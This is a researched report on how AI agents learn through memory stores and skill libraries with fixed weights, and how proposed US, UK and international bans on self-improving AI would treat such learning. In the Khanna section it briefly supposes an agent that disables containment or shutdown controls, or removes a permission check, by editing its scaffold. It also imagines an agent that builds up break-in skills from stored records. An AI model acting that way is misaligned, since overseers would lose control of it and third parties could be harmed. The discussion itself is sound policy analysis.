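# Agent memory, skill libraries and accumulated context under bans on self-modifying AI

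## How an AI agent can learn while its model stays fixed

An AI agent is a language model joined to ordinary software that turns the model's output into actions, such as opening a web page, running a program or editing a file. A developer trains the model by setting its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to a given input. After release, the weights normally stay the same until the developer brings out a new version. Many agents still get better at their work in the meantime, because their software saves something from each task, such as a program that worked or a note about a website, and gives it to the model when a similar task comes up. Researchers call this non-parametric learning because it happens outside the weights, which are also called parameters.

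Several proposals would ban AI systems that modify or improve themselves, but most leave open whether the ban covers an agent that keeps notes on its own work. The answer depends largely on which parts of the agent count as "the system", so it helps to identify those parts first.

### The parts of an agent

Suppose a small firm uses an agent to enter its invoices on a large customer's web portal. The portal's "Submit" button only saves a draft. To send the invoice, the user has to reload the page and press a "Release" button that appears only after the reload.

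In *WebFovea* (2026), a design for web-browsing agents, the model receives a picture of the page and replies with one action at a time. The software around the model performs the action and returns the result. This software is called the scaffold, though many developers call it the "harness". The actions it offers the model (click, type, open a file, run a command) are called tools. The context is everything the model receives for one reply: standing instructions, the list of tools, the task, the latest picture of the page and a record of the steps so far.

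Some agents also have a memory store, which is data outside the weights that the agent can write to and later read back into its context. The store can be as simple as a folder of text documents, as in the hosted agents described in Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, which open and edit these documents with the same tools they use for any other file.

When the first invoice arrives, the scaffold assembles the context and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a closing message for the user or a request for a tool. If it requests a tool, the scaffold runs the tool, appends the result to the context and queries the model again, repeating this until the closing message comes. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for Codex, OpenAI's software agent. Codex sends the conversation so far with every request, because it treats each request as independent of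 the last. So even within a single task, the model has only as much of the earlier steps as the scaffold passes along.

The model fills in the form on the portal, presses "Submit" and gets a green tick, but then finds nothing in the list of sent invoices. It enters the invoice again, which leaves two drafts. After some searching, it reloads the page and finds "Release". The invoice goes out and the session ends.

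When another invoice arrives the next morning, the scaffold sends the same instructions and tools to the same weights, and the agent searches the list of sent invoices again. *SoK*, a survey of reusable agent procedures (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), gives a similar example of a coding agent that has fixed one kind of error a hundred times and still treats the next one as new.

### Reading, acting, feedback, writing

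Writing to a memory store after each task breaks the repetition. *Memento-Skills* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which describes an agent that keeps its procedures in files, divides the cycle into five steps: observe, read, act, feedback, write. For the invoice agent, the steps are as follows.

1. Observe: the scaffold takes in the new task.
2. Read: it searches the store for anything about this portal and adds what it finds to the context.
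3. Act: the model works through the form.
4. Feedback: something shows whether the work succeeded. That could be the portal's list of sent invoices, a correction from a clerk, or a second model acting as judge.
5. Write: the agent adds an item to the store or revises an old one.

In the paper's notation θ stands for the weights and M for the memory. Over one turn of the cycle,

θ(t+1) = θ(t)

M(t+1) = Write(M(t), r(t))

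where t counts the tasks and r(t) is the feedback on task t. The second line is a shortened form. In *Memento-Skills* the Write operation also takes the situation and the action, since "failed" is a useless thing to remember without a record of what the agent tried. The first line looks too trivial to write down, but *MOIRA* (2026), a design for a share-trading agent, lists it among its update equations, as a statement that experience changes the memory and never the model.

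How the agent's behaviour can change when θ does not is clearest from the rule for choosing an action:

π(a | s, M) = Σ μ(c | s, M) · p(a | s, c), summed over the items c in M

Here π is the probability that the whole agent takes action a in situation s. The term μ is the probability that the search picks item c from memory, and p is the probability that the model, with its weights fixed, takes action a when its context contains both s and c.

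Suppose, with invented numbers, that the store holds a single item, about date formats, and that with this item in its context the model goes straight to "Release" 5% of the time. After the first failures, the agent adds a note: "Submit only saves a draft; reload the page and press Release." With this note in its context, the model does the right thing 95% of the time. The search finds the note 90% of the time and otherwise returns the item about date formats. The agent's chance of getting it right is now 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 86%. Every value of p is unchanged, and the model would have followed such a note before if it had been given one.

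*Memento 2* (Wang, 2025), the theoretical work behind *Memento-Skills*, treats the cycle as a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and reward. The agent writes down how well its actions turned out and reads that record to act better. Wang proves that as the memory covers more of the situations an agent can meet, the agent's behaviour approaches the best possible. The proof assumes that reading leaves the agent no worse off and that feedback is informative. Either condition can fail in real agents, because a search can bring up the wrong note and a green tick can mean only that a draft was saved.

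*Real-Time Procedural Learning From Experience for AI Agents* (Bi, Hu and Nasir, 2025) reports a more ordinary gain. The researchers tested one agent on several models, with and without a memory of past actions, using 112 everyday tasks on copies of 11 common websites. Each memory entry recorded the state of the page before the action, the agent's goal, the action and the state of the page afterwards. The system retrieved entries whose page resembled the current one and ranked them by how similar the goals were. Averaged over the models, success rose from 40.3% to 44.1% with the memory. On tasks that the agent completed at least once in five tries, the average number of steps fell from 25.2 to 20.2. The memory usually helped, but not always. When one success in five tries was enough, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly worse with it (59.8%) than without it (60.7%). The researchers work for the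 company that makes the agent.

### How long the lesson lasts

The invoice agent learned something on the first morning, before it had a memory store. Once it found the "Release" button, that discovery stayed in its context, so it could have sent ten more invoices in the same session without trouble. An agent can learn within one conversation because its context grows as the task goes on. In Wang's example, which predates agents, GPT-3 was given a few English sentences with their French translations and could then translate a new sentence with no change to its weights.

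Such learning is limited in both size and time. A model can take in only a limited amount of text in one call, its context window, and the scaffold has to shorten a conversation that gets too long for it. Codex does this by compaction, which replaces the conversation with a smaller set of items. One of those items is encrypted, so a user cannot always read even this short-lived memory. In Anthropic's system, everything the agent has built up disappears by default when the session ends.

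An agent needs a memory store to keep what it learns between sessions. The small research agent in *Context engineering* (He, 2026) reads eight long reviews, each on a species that biologists use to study ageing. If its first session establishes that the killifish lives four to six months, the second can start from that finding only if the agent wrote it to a file. Memory can also be updated after sessions end. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a background job in which a model goes through a memory store and up to 100 transcripts of past sessions, then produces a new store with duplicates merged and outdated entries replaced. The job involves no training and leaves the old store unchanged, so the developer can reject the new one. Stored memories can also be temporary. The trading agent in *MOIRA* carries its three most recent daily records forward and drops older ones, while a separate, longer-lived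 set of trading rules stays frozen during testing.

Training changes θ itself. The agent then doesn't have to search for the lesson or keep it in the context, but a developer has to collect data and run the training, and the update can damage things the model used to do well. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) points out that it is also hard to find a given fact in the weights or remove it, which is a large part of why most agents in use keep their memories outside the model. Training and external memory can still hold the same content. *Route to Remember* (2026) reports that training the kind of user memory that agents now keep as text into a model's weights worked well for recent facts, but that older ones faded.

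A model is therefore "frozen" only for a period of time. Wang notes in a footnote that his agents' weights may also change through occasional updates, on a much slower schedule than the memory.

### Five versions of the invoice agent

The firm's agent can turn its bad morning into lasting improvement in at least five ways.

(a) The agent saves the sentence about "Submit" and "Release" as a note. This adds one line of text to the store, and the model still works through the form click by click.

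(b) The agent saves a working script. After successfully submitting one invoice, it writes a short program that fills in the form, reloads the page and presses the second button, and it runs that program from then on. *WebXSkill* (2026) gives web agents a library of such programs for recurring tasks, such as searching for a product or filling in a form, so they don't have to work out the steps each time. A stored procedure of this kind is called a skill. Jiang and colleagues distinguish a skill from a tool, which performs one fixed operation, and from a stored memory, which records what happened. A skill includes the conditions under which it applies, the steps to take and a test for when to stop. In the equations, (b) is still a change to M, though part of M is now software that acts on the world.

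(c) The script goes to every copy of the agent. Once one agent has worked out how to use the portal, a thousand others don't have to. The agents can even run on different models. In *Scalable Behaviour Cloning on Browser Using via Skill Distillation* (2026), where the skills are written instructions, one model can write a skill and a smaller, cheaper one can carry it out. Commercial products already support sharing. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* offers stores that several agents can use at once, and some agents can write to them while others can only read.

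(d) The agent rewrites its own planning and retrieval code. Suppose the note existed but the search kept missing it. The agent reads its logs, finds the fault and changes the code that searches the store and the code that decides when to check its work. *Continual learning for AI agents* (Chase, 2026) describes a procedure like this, in which a coding agent studies the logs of many runs and proposes changes to the harness. (Chase's company sells tools for collecting such logs.) θ stays fixed, and M may stay fixed too. The changes are to μ and Write, the rules by which the agent uses its memory.

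(e) The agent's logs help to train the next model. The developer gathers records of thousands of sessions, including those on this portal, and trains on them. The next model then presses "Release" without using a note, script or search. Chase observes that the same logs can feed all three layers (the memory, the harness and the model), so (a), (d) and (e) may begin with the same file.

A rule that covered only changes to the weights would apply to (e) but not to the other four. In (e), however, people choose the logs, start the training run and release a different model, so the agent does not modify itself.

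*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) defines a self-evolving agent as one that changes its parameters, context, tools or architecture based on its own experience, in order to do better later. The change must persist, and the agent must be able to start the learning itself. By this definition, (a) can qualify if the agent decides unprompted to write the note, and (d) clearly qualifies. Version (e) is a marginal case, because the survey describes learning that waits on outside data or schedules as "passive". The survey's notation treats the model and its context together as the parameters of the agent's policy, so a new note changes the parameters, whereas in *Memento-Skills* it does not.

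In *Dynamic Agent Skills*, Li (2026) likewise counts the skill library as part of the agent's state and any update to it as a learning rule, which would include (b). Industry usage is no stricter, and Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) advertises the background job that tidies memory files as a way to help agents "self-improve".

Version (c) is a difficult case for all of these views. A copy that receives the script has changed without any experience of its own, and whether "the system" learned from its own work depends on whether the term means one copy or all of them. Which of the five versions counts as the system modifying itself?

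## What proposed bans on self-improving AI say, and what they leave unclear

Proposals to ban self-improving AI describe what they would prohibit in a few short phrases, such as "improve itself", "modify its own functions" and "AI systems or their components". Most of their proponents seem to worry about an AI system that designs its own successor faster than anyone can follow. An agent that keeps a folder of notes about an invoice portal is very different, but the wording might still cover it, depending on how a court or regulator would read terms that the drafters mostly left undefined.

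None of the proposals is law. They include a statement by scientists, a campaign group's policy plan, a research institute's draft treaty, a British private member's bill and three proposals from members of the US Congress, one of which does not include a ban.

### Improving "itself"

The shortest text comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which the scientists agreed on in Beijing, includes the red line that no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval ...". The statement has no legal force.

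The words "able to" make this a rule about capacity, so an agent that could improve itself unprompted would cross the line even before it did so. The line also requires both approval and assistance. If a manager at the invoicing firm ticks a box that turns memory on, that may well be explicit approval. Assistance is harder to establish. A clerk who corrects the agent's mistakes is assisting it, but an agent that checks the list of sent invoices and works out the lesson alone has had no assistance, even if the manager approved.

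IDAIS says only that "copy or improve itself" includes exact copies and the creation of new AI systems of similar or greater abilities. A saved note is neither, but the word "includes" means the list may not be complete. The scientists also want to make developers responsible for showing that their systems won't cross a red line. If notes count as improvement, the developer of an agent that can write to its own memory store could hardly show this without removing the write access.

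Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act is worded more narrowly. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), relying on CNBC's account of a summary Khanna had shared, reports that the bill would ban models that recursively self-improve, as well as models that alter, without human involvement, their central goals or the controls that contain them and shut them down. Developers could go ahead only once federal safeguards were in place and a new agency had approved the work. As of late September 2026, Khanna had announced the bill but not introduced it.

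"Recursively" usually means that each improvement makes the system better at producing the next one. The note about the "Release" button makes the agent better at sending invoices but not at writing notes, so on this reading it falls outside the ban. Rewriting the retrieval code is closer to recursive improvement, because better retrieval makes every later note more useful.

If the final text keeps both parts of the summary, the ban will cover more than changes to weights, at least where containment and shutdown controls are concerned, though the word "models" might suggest otherwise. These controls are mostly ordinary software that surrounds a model, and an agent could disable them by editing a file. An agent that rewrote its own scaffold and removed a permission check in the process could break the rule even if its weights θ were unchanged.

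### "Can easily be modified"

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed the broadest of the American bills. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause work on advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) announced the bill on 3 September 2026, and the two lawmakers unveiled it on 23 September. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes it as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, though several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it.

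Learning outside the weights could matter to this bill in three places, one of which is the definition of superintelligence. Under Sanders and Casar's early summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a system is superintelligent if it equals or surpasses people across a broad range of tasks, or if it "can easily be modified" to do so. Adding a memory store is one of the easiest modifications, since it can amount to copying a folder. If a skill library would raise a model to the human level, the model might qualify as superintelligent even before the library is added. A regulator who took the phrase seriously would have to test each model with the best memory that anyone could readily give it.

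The September bill may have dropped the phrase. The accounts of the bill by Cappelletti and by Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, give the definition without it. They also describe a system that exceeds human performance, whereas the early summary used "match or exceed". An agent that only equalled people would meet the summary's definition but not the later one.

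The pause might also affect agents that save notes or skills. Stan reports that it would apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more computing operations. Writing notes doesn't add to that count, so an agent built on a model below the threshold could keep learning indefinitely without crossing it. For an agent built on a model above the threshold, it is unclear whether saving a skill counts as developing the system or only using it.

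The bill also refers to a system's ability to change its own functions, but published accounts disagree on whether it bans systems with that ability or treats the ability as a warning sign. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. Stan, working from the sponsors' section-by-section summary, calls self-change a warning sign to watch for. An invoice agent that writes its own scripts might be illegal under the ban Roll Call describes, but on Stan's account it would only prompt an official to look more closely.

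Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. For self-modification, the strength of this objection depends on what "functions" means. The ban would cover few products in ordinary use if the word means the agent's basic machinery, but if it means the things the agent can do, the ban would cover every agent with a skill library, including products whose makers advertise the feature.

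### AI that builds AI

Some proposals regulate the use of AI to make other AI and avoid the word "itself". *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, Bilge and colleagues, 2024), a policy plan from the British campaign group ControlAI, proposes a rule called "No AIs improving AIs". The rule would stop people from using "found systems" to create or improve other found systems. A found system is software that developers found through mathematical optimisation rather than wrote by hand. Every large language model is a found system in this sense, because its developers wrote a training program, which then adjusted billions of weights until the model performed well.

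The term "found systems" covers nearly all useful AI, as a critic on an online forum objected. This breadth does less damage than it might because the rule restricts only one use of these systems. A language model could still translate a letter or enter an invoice.

It is less clear whether the script in version (b) is a found system. No person wrote it by hand, but no optimisation process found it either, at least not directly, since optimisation produced the model that wrote it. If a found system must meet both halves of the definition, the script isn't one, and a model may write and improve such scripts without limit. If the first half is enough, everything a coding assistant writes is a found system, and the assistant may not fix bugs in its own code.

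An agent can also drift across this line. Suppose it writes twenty versions of the invoice script, runs them all, keeps the fastest and repeats the process the next night. That is a search guided by a score, which is roughly what optimisation means. The final script looks much like the first, and an inspector reading it couldn't tell that a search had produced it. Notes are a simpler case because a sentence about a button isn't software.

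The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that has long warned about superintelligence, has drafted an international agreement (2025) intended to keep AI from becoming more capable. It would limit the scale of training, measured in computing operations, and prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. No state has adopted it. The firm that runs the invoice agent does no training or research, so neither restriction clearly applies to it. A laboratory working on better memory designs is more exposed, because a design that made the same model much more capable could count as an advance towards superintelligence even if it used no additional training.

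The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, from Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan, contains no ban. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from Whitesides' office, lists three duties, all for federal evaluators. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, would track how well AI systems autonomously research and develop later AI models. Evaluators would also test models for this ability before release, and could ask developers for internal figures on AI-driven development, including estimates of the work completed without human review.

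Here "self-improving" means AI that helps to build the next model, which doesn't include an agent's memory. The vagueness also matters less in a monitoring law. If officials interpret the term too broadly, a company files an unnecessary form, whereas the same mistake under the Sanders-Casar bill could lead to a prosecution.

### The British bill, clause by clause

The most detailed text is ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, written with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg (ControlAI, *UK ASI Draft Bill*). The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill based on it on 8 September 2026. According to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026), Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law, and Parliament scheduled the second reading for 13 November.

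More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to back the bill. He declined, but *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government was exploring narrower measures. Private members' bills rarely become law without government support.

Stan's report refers to Sobel's version by a shorter name, the Artificial Superintelligence Bill. The bill's central definition, as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, matches ControlAI's draft almost word for word. The clause numbers below are from the draft.

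Section 2 defines an AI system by its capacity to adapt, meaning that it can change its behaviour, in response to inputs or changes in its surroundings, in ways its developers did not fully specify in advance. The definition does not depend on weights. A model with fixed weights already adapts to its inputs, and an agent with a memory store adapts more. On a natural reading, "the system" is the whole agent, including its scaffold and memory, which weakens the argument that only the model counts.

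Section 3 of Sobel's bill defines a superintelligent system as one that could seriously damage national security because it can neutralise, circumvent or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The section contains nothing about self-improvement. When Sobel introduced the bill, he described superintelligent AI as "capable of improving itself, replicating itself and resisting attempts to shut it down", but an AI system could meet the legal definition without changing at all.

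Section 6 covers self-improvement. It creates a category of "precursor accelerants", objectives that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or more feasible, and requires the minister to include automated AI research and development in that category. This is the objective of enabling AI systems, acting with "material autonomy", to do a substantial part of AI research and development. The draft's examples include designing, testing or optimising "AI systems or their components", generating data to improve them, and modifying feedback, reward or self-correction mechanisms.

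Version (d) of the invoice agent fits this list closely. The agent modifies its retrieval code, which is plausibly a component of an AI system, and the code that decides when to check its work, which is plausibly a self-correction mechanism. In version (a), the agent uses a self-correction mechanism when it notices that an invoice failed and writes down why, but it doesn't design or modify one. The script in version (b) is an intermediate case, since a saved program could count as a new component.

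An agent has material autonomy if it determines or materially influences the objectives, designs or methods, and no person has specified or approved them before each material stage. Version (d) would therefore fall outside the rule if a manager read and approved every proposed rewrite. The draft requires only human approval, while IDAIS also requires human assistance. The draft doesn't define "material stage", so it's unclear whether an agent that makes forty small edits a night would need approval for each one.

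Section 14 makes it an offence to engage intentionally in such activities. The maximum penalty is life imprisonment for a person and £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, for a company. Presumably no one wants these penalties to apply to a firm whose agent repaired its own search function. A defence lawyer would point to the requirement that the objective make superintelligence significantly more likely. A prosecutor could reply that the minister has to list automated research as a whole, and that this settles the question for everything within it. The draft also has cross-referencing errors. The definition of material autonomy refers to its own subsection when it must mean the previous one, and the section on penalties cites a subsection of section 14 that does not exist.

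Sections 7, 8 and 13 instead apply a test based on what the system can do. Section 5 lists four "precursor skills": cyberattack, human manipulation, acquiring financial resources and developing high-risk technology such as weapons. Under section 7, activities designed to produce a "material improvement" in one of these skills count as helping to develop superintelligence. Under section 13, an improvement is material if a qualified expert would see a meaningful increase in the system's capacity.

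None of this depends on how the improvement came about. Suppose an agent kept records of successful break-ins and used them to get into computer networks it couldn't enter before. Its skill would have improved materially with no change to the model, and if its operator had designed it to improve this way, the operator could be committing an offence. Under section 8, a material improvement also creates a presumption that the activity carried a substantial risk. These rules don't cover the invoice agent, because it gets better only at invoices. Although sending bills involves money, the draft counts only skills that a system exercises independently, and the firm decides whom to bill and for what.

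The compulsory precautions fit learning outside the weights less well. Section 13 requires the minister to make rules on filtering training data, and on stopping "training, fine-tuning, reinforcement, or other optimisation processes" from rewarding the listed skills. It doesn't require a rule on what an agent may write to its memory store, although the minister could add one. The duties fall on "persons developing AI systems", and the draft doesn't make clear whether that includes customers whose agents build up skill libraries.

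**Section 17(7)** defines what a court must confiscate, and normally destroy, after a conviction for developing, deploying or operating superintelligence. The definition covers "any item, whether tangible or intangible" used in or produced by the system's development or operation, which surely includes a memory store. The illustrative list that follows names model weights, datasets, source code, hardware, technical documents and copies of any of these, but not memory stores or skill libraries.

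Naming skill libraries explicitly would still be safer. The entry for source code covers only software specifically designed or adapted for developing superintelligence, so a library of ordinary-looking scripts would be covered only by the general wording. And since one model can use skills that another wrote, a court that destroyed the weights but overlooked the library would leave much of what the system had learned available to its successor.

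The enforcement powers apply more widely than the precautions. Under section 25, inspectors may demand records in a "legible and intelligible form", which is easier to provide for a folder of notes than for an encrypted memory. Section 27 lets the minister order a company to preserve data unaltered, and the company would break such an order if its agent kept editing its memory store as usual. Under section 29, the minister can give emergency directions when a listed skill approaches a dangerous level in a system that a person has "developed or operated". That wording would cover a company that runs an agent but has never trained a model.

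### The five versions under each text

The table applies the proposals to the invoice agent. It assumes that in versions (a) to (d) the agent acts unprompted and nobody approves the change, and that in version (e) people choose the logs and run the training. A dagger marks an answer that is inferred because the public wording leaves a relevant term undefined or does not address the situation.

| Proposal | (a) Agent saves a note | (b) Agent saves a script | (c) All copies get the script | (d) Agent rewrites its planning and retrieval code | (e) Developer trains the next model on logs |
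|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS red line | Unclear† | Unclear† | Unclear† | Probably covered† | Not covered, since people approve and assist† |
| "No AIs improving AIs" | Probably not covered† | Unclear† | Unclear† | Unclear† | Unclear, since a found system supplied the data† |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Unclear† | Possibly a change to its own functions† | Possibly, as in (b)† | Probably a change to its own functions† | Under the pause if training uses 10^25 operations or more |
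| Khanna's planned bill | Probably not covered† | Probably not covered† | Probably not covered† | Possibly; more clearly if it changes containment or shutdown controls† | Not self-modification, but a frontier model would need a licence† |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Probably not covered† | Probably not covered† | Probably not covered† | Possibly restricted research† | Subject to the limits on training† |
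| Whitesides-Harrigan bill | No ban or monitoring† | No ban or monitoring† | No ban or monitoring† | Probably no monitoring† | No ban; monitoring if AI does the development work† |
| ControlAI's UK draft | Probably not covered† | Probably not covered† | Probably not covered† | Probably covered, unless a person approves each stage† | Training precautions apply; automated research only if AI directs the work† |

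Of the four versions that leave the weights alone, (d) is the most likely to fall under the proposed bans. Version (e), which does change the weights, mostly falls outside the wording on self-improvement because people are in charge of it, and the proposals cover it through limits on training, licences and precautions instead. The proposals barely distinguish (b) from (c). A script that helps one firm and a script that reaches a thousand copies overnight get the same answer in every row, although their effects could be very different.

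### The case for an exemption and the case against

Legislators could remove much of this uncertainty by explicitly exempting learning that happens outside a model's weights. The argument for this exemption has five premises.

1. The model is unchanged. After a thousand saved notes, the weights are still the ones that the developer tested before release.
2. The gains are modest. Notes and scripts make an agent quicker and more reliable at tasks it could nearly do already, and they don't give it new kinds of ability.
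3. The memory is readable. A person can open the store and see what the agent has learned, which nobody can do with a set of weights.
4. The learning is reversible. Deleting the note or restoring an earlier copy of the store returns the agent to its former behaviour.
5. The learning stays local. What one firm's agent learns about one portal affects that firm and no one else.

If all five premises hold, a ban could exempt such learning and still serve its purpose of stopping AI systems from becoming more dangerous in ways that people can't foresee or undo. Premise 1 supports the claim that the system has not modified itself at all. Someone who counts memory as part of the system will reject that claim, and would have to use the other four premises to justify the exemption as an exception for a harmless kind of self-modification. Premises 3 and 4 depend on each other, because the power to delete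 a harmful note is of little use to someone who can't tell which note is harmful.

The opposing argument has four premises, numbered here from 6 to keep them apart.

6. What matters is the behaviour of the whole agent. In the equations for the invoice agent, π changed a great deal while θ stayed the same, and a customer or a victim deals with π.
7. Small gains can accumulate. A skill can help an agent to acquire further skills, so a modest improvement at each step does not guarantee a modest total.
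8. Being outside the weights does not make memory readable, reversible or local. A store can hold long programs or encrypted items, thousands of agents can share it, and deleting a script does not undo what the agent did with it.
9. An exemption would change what developers build. If the law stopped at the weights, companies would have a reason to put more of an agent's ability into its memory and scaffold, and they could later use the same records to train a new model.

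On this view, an exemption would make the ban ineffective because it would allow the same result by another route. But premise 8 does not contradict premises 3 to 5 outright. Some agents, but not all, keep a short file of plain sentences for a single user. A legislator who accepted this could exempt memory on conditions, such as readable text or a limit on sharing. The dispute would then be over which conditions would keep the ban effective and whether an inspector could check them.

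## Written notes and reusable code in an agent's memory

A legislator who wanted to exempt some kinds of memory could start by separating written notes from reusable code. The rule might let the invoice agent save its sentence about the "Release" button, as in version (a), but restrict the script in version (b). How well this would work depends on how agents use notes and code, and on how much they would lose if they could keep only notes.

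### Voyager's library of programs

The best-known early skill library belonged to an agent that played Minecraft, a video game in which players gather raw materials and craft them into increasingly advanced tools. In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, control a character by writing JavaScript programs. They did not train the model further, so whatever the agent learned had to be stored outside its weights.

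Each round began with a choice of task, which the researchers call the automatic curriculum. GPT-4 received a description of the character's belongings and surroundings, a list of the tasks the character had completed or failed, and the general goal of discovering as many different things as possible. GPT-4 then proposed a task that was new but not too hard.

One such task was to craft a stone shovel. GPT-4 wrote a program for it, and the scaffold ran the program in the game. Messages from the game showed that the character lacked two sticks and the planks to make them, so GPT-4 added code to check for both and make whatever was missing. GPT-4 also received error messages. When a program tried to craft an "acacia axe", the error showed that Minecraft has no such item, and GPT-4 changed the code to make a wooden axe.

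After each attempt, a separate GPT-4 call checked the character's state to determine whether the task was complete and, if it wasn't, suggested a fix. The agent had four rounds to get a program right before it moved on to another task. Once a program passed this check, the scaffold saved it in the library under a short description written by GPT-3.5, a cheaper model.

For a later task, GPT-3.5 drafted a rough plan. The scaffold used this plan and feedback from the game to search for the five programs whose descriptions were closest in meaning, then put those programs into GPT-4's context. New programs could call old ones, so a program for fighting zombies could start by calling one that makes a sword.

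Over 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times more than the agents the researchers compared it with. It also reached the first milestone, wooden tools, up to 15.3 times faster. The other agents were weak competition because the researchers had to adapt them from text tasks, and only one, AutoGPT, reached any milestone. A more useful comparison is with Voyager without its skill library. The numbers below are average rounds of prompting, so lower is better.

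| Agent | Wooden tools | Stone tools | Iron tools | Diamond tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | 92 | 94 | 135 | Never |
| Voyager without its library | 7 | 9 | 29 | Never |
| Voyager | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102, in one run of three |

Voyager's well-known figure of 15.3 is 92 divided by 6, and the skill library accounts for very little of it. Without the library, Voyager reached wooden tools one round later and stone tools two rounds sooner. The library started to help at iron tools, and Voyager reached diamond tools in one of three runs with it and none of three without it. This pattern fits the idea that skills build on one another, but the diamond result is weak evidence because there were so few runs. Other parts of the loop mattered at least as much as the library. Removing the judge cut the number of items found by 73%, and choosing tasks at random cut it by 93%.

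The researchers also moved the library to a new world, where the character started with nothing and had three attempts at making each of four things it had never made before. Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts, taking about 19 rounds on average. Without the library, it succeeded in 11 and took about 30 rounds. AutoGPT failed every attempt without Voyager's library and succeeded in four with it. Both agents used GPT-4, so the test shows that skills can move between scaffolds, but not whether they would help a different model.

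### Skills that the agent repairs

Voyager mainly added new skills to its library, while the agent described in *Memento-Skills* also repairs the skills it already has. Each skill is a folder containing any scripts and prompts it needs, plus a text file, SKILL.md, that explains what the skill is for and how to use it. The agent starts with five basic skills, such as searching the web and using a command line. If none of its skills suits a new task, it can write another.

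During learning, a judge model marks each answer, and the system keeps a running success rate for every skill. After a failure, the agent saves a general tip. A model then reads the record of the attempt and picks the skill most responsible for the error. The system rewrites the files in that skill's folder. If a skill keeps failing, the system replaces its whole approach or creates a new skill.

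Before the rewrite takes effect, the system makes up a test case, runs the new version on it and has the judge score the result. If the new version fails, the system restores the old one. Otherwise, the agent tries the original question again.

A component called the router decides which skill to use. It supplies μ, the search probability in the equation for the invoice agent. The router is a small language model that converts the task q and the description of each skill d into lists of numbers, u(q) and e(d). It scores each skill by multiplying the two lists together entry by entry and adding up the results:

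s(d, q) = e(d) · u(q)

μ(d | q) = exp(s(d, q)/τ) / Σ exp(s(d′, q)/τ), summed over all skills d′

The number τ controls how strongly the router prefers the highest score. When τ is small, the top skill nearly always wins.

To train this router, the developers collected about 8,000 public skills and sampled about 3,000 of them. For each sampled skill, a language model invented requests that the skill should handle and similar-sounding requests that needed something else. Training raised the scores of the right matches and lowered the scores of the wrong ones. On 140 invented requests, the router's first choice was correct 60% of the time, compared with 54% before training. The share of real tasks that the agent completed rose only from 79% to 80%.

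The agent in the paper learns "without updating LLM parameters", but it contains a router whose weights its developers changed in advance by training it on invented requests. The agent doesn't retrain the router as it works. But a developer could retrain such a small model every night on the agent's own successes and failures. This ordinary training would keep improving μ while leaving the main model's weights θ unchanged. A law that exempts agents with frozen weights would therefore have to specify which model must stay frozen.

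The experiments, run mainly with Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash, compared the full agent with a version that could retrieve and use skills but not rewrite them or discover new ones. On GAIA, a set of practical questions that require web browsing and several steps of reasoning, the full agent answered 66.0% of the test questions correctly, against 52.3% for the limited version. On Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of expert-written academic questions, the full agent scored 38.7%, against 17.9%.

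The GAIA gain is about nine questions out of 65, and it is hard to explain. The researchers found that most of the skills the agent had improved during training never came up in the test, because the questions had too little in common. Perhaps a few general skills produced most of the gain. The HLE result is easier to understand. The library grew from five skills to 235, and HLE's questions fall into eight subjects, so a skill that the agent had refined on one biology question often helped with another.

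### Lessons in words

Other agents store written advice instead of programs. In *ReasoningBank*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) built a memory of short lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few lines of content. When the agent finishes a task, a judge model labels the attempt a success or a failure. The agent then extracts strategies from successes and warnings from failures, and adds them to the memory. For each new task, the scaffold retrieves the lessons from the most similar past tasks and puts them into the model's standing instructions.

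The researchers tested this on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic copies of websites such as an online shop and a discussion forum. The success rate rose from 40.5% to 48.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.7% to 53.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 41.7% to 46.3% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the shopping tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent scored 46.5% when it learned only from successes and 49.7% when it also learned from failures.

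The judge was right only 72.7% of the time on those tasks, so the agent must have drawn some lessons from failures it mistook for successes. But the agent's success rate hardly changed when the researchers simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90%. One plausible reason is that a model can ignore advice that doesn't fit the current page.

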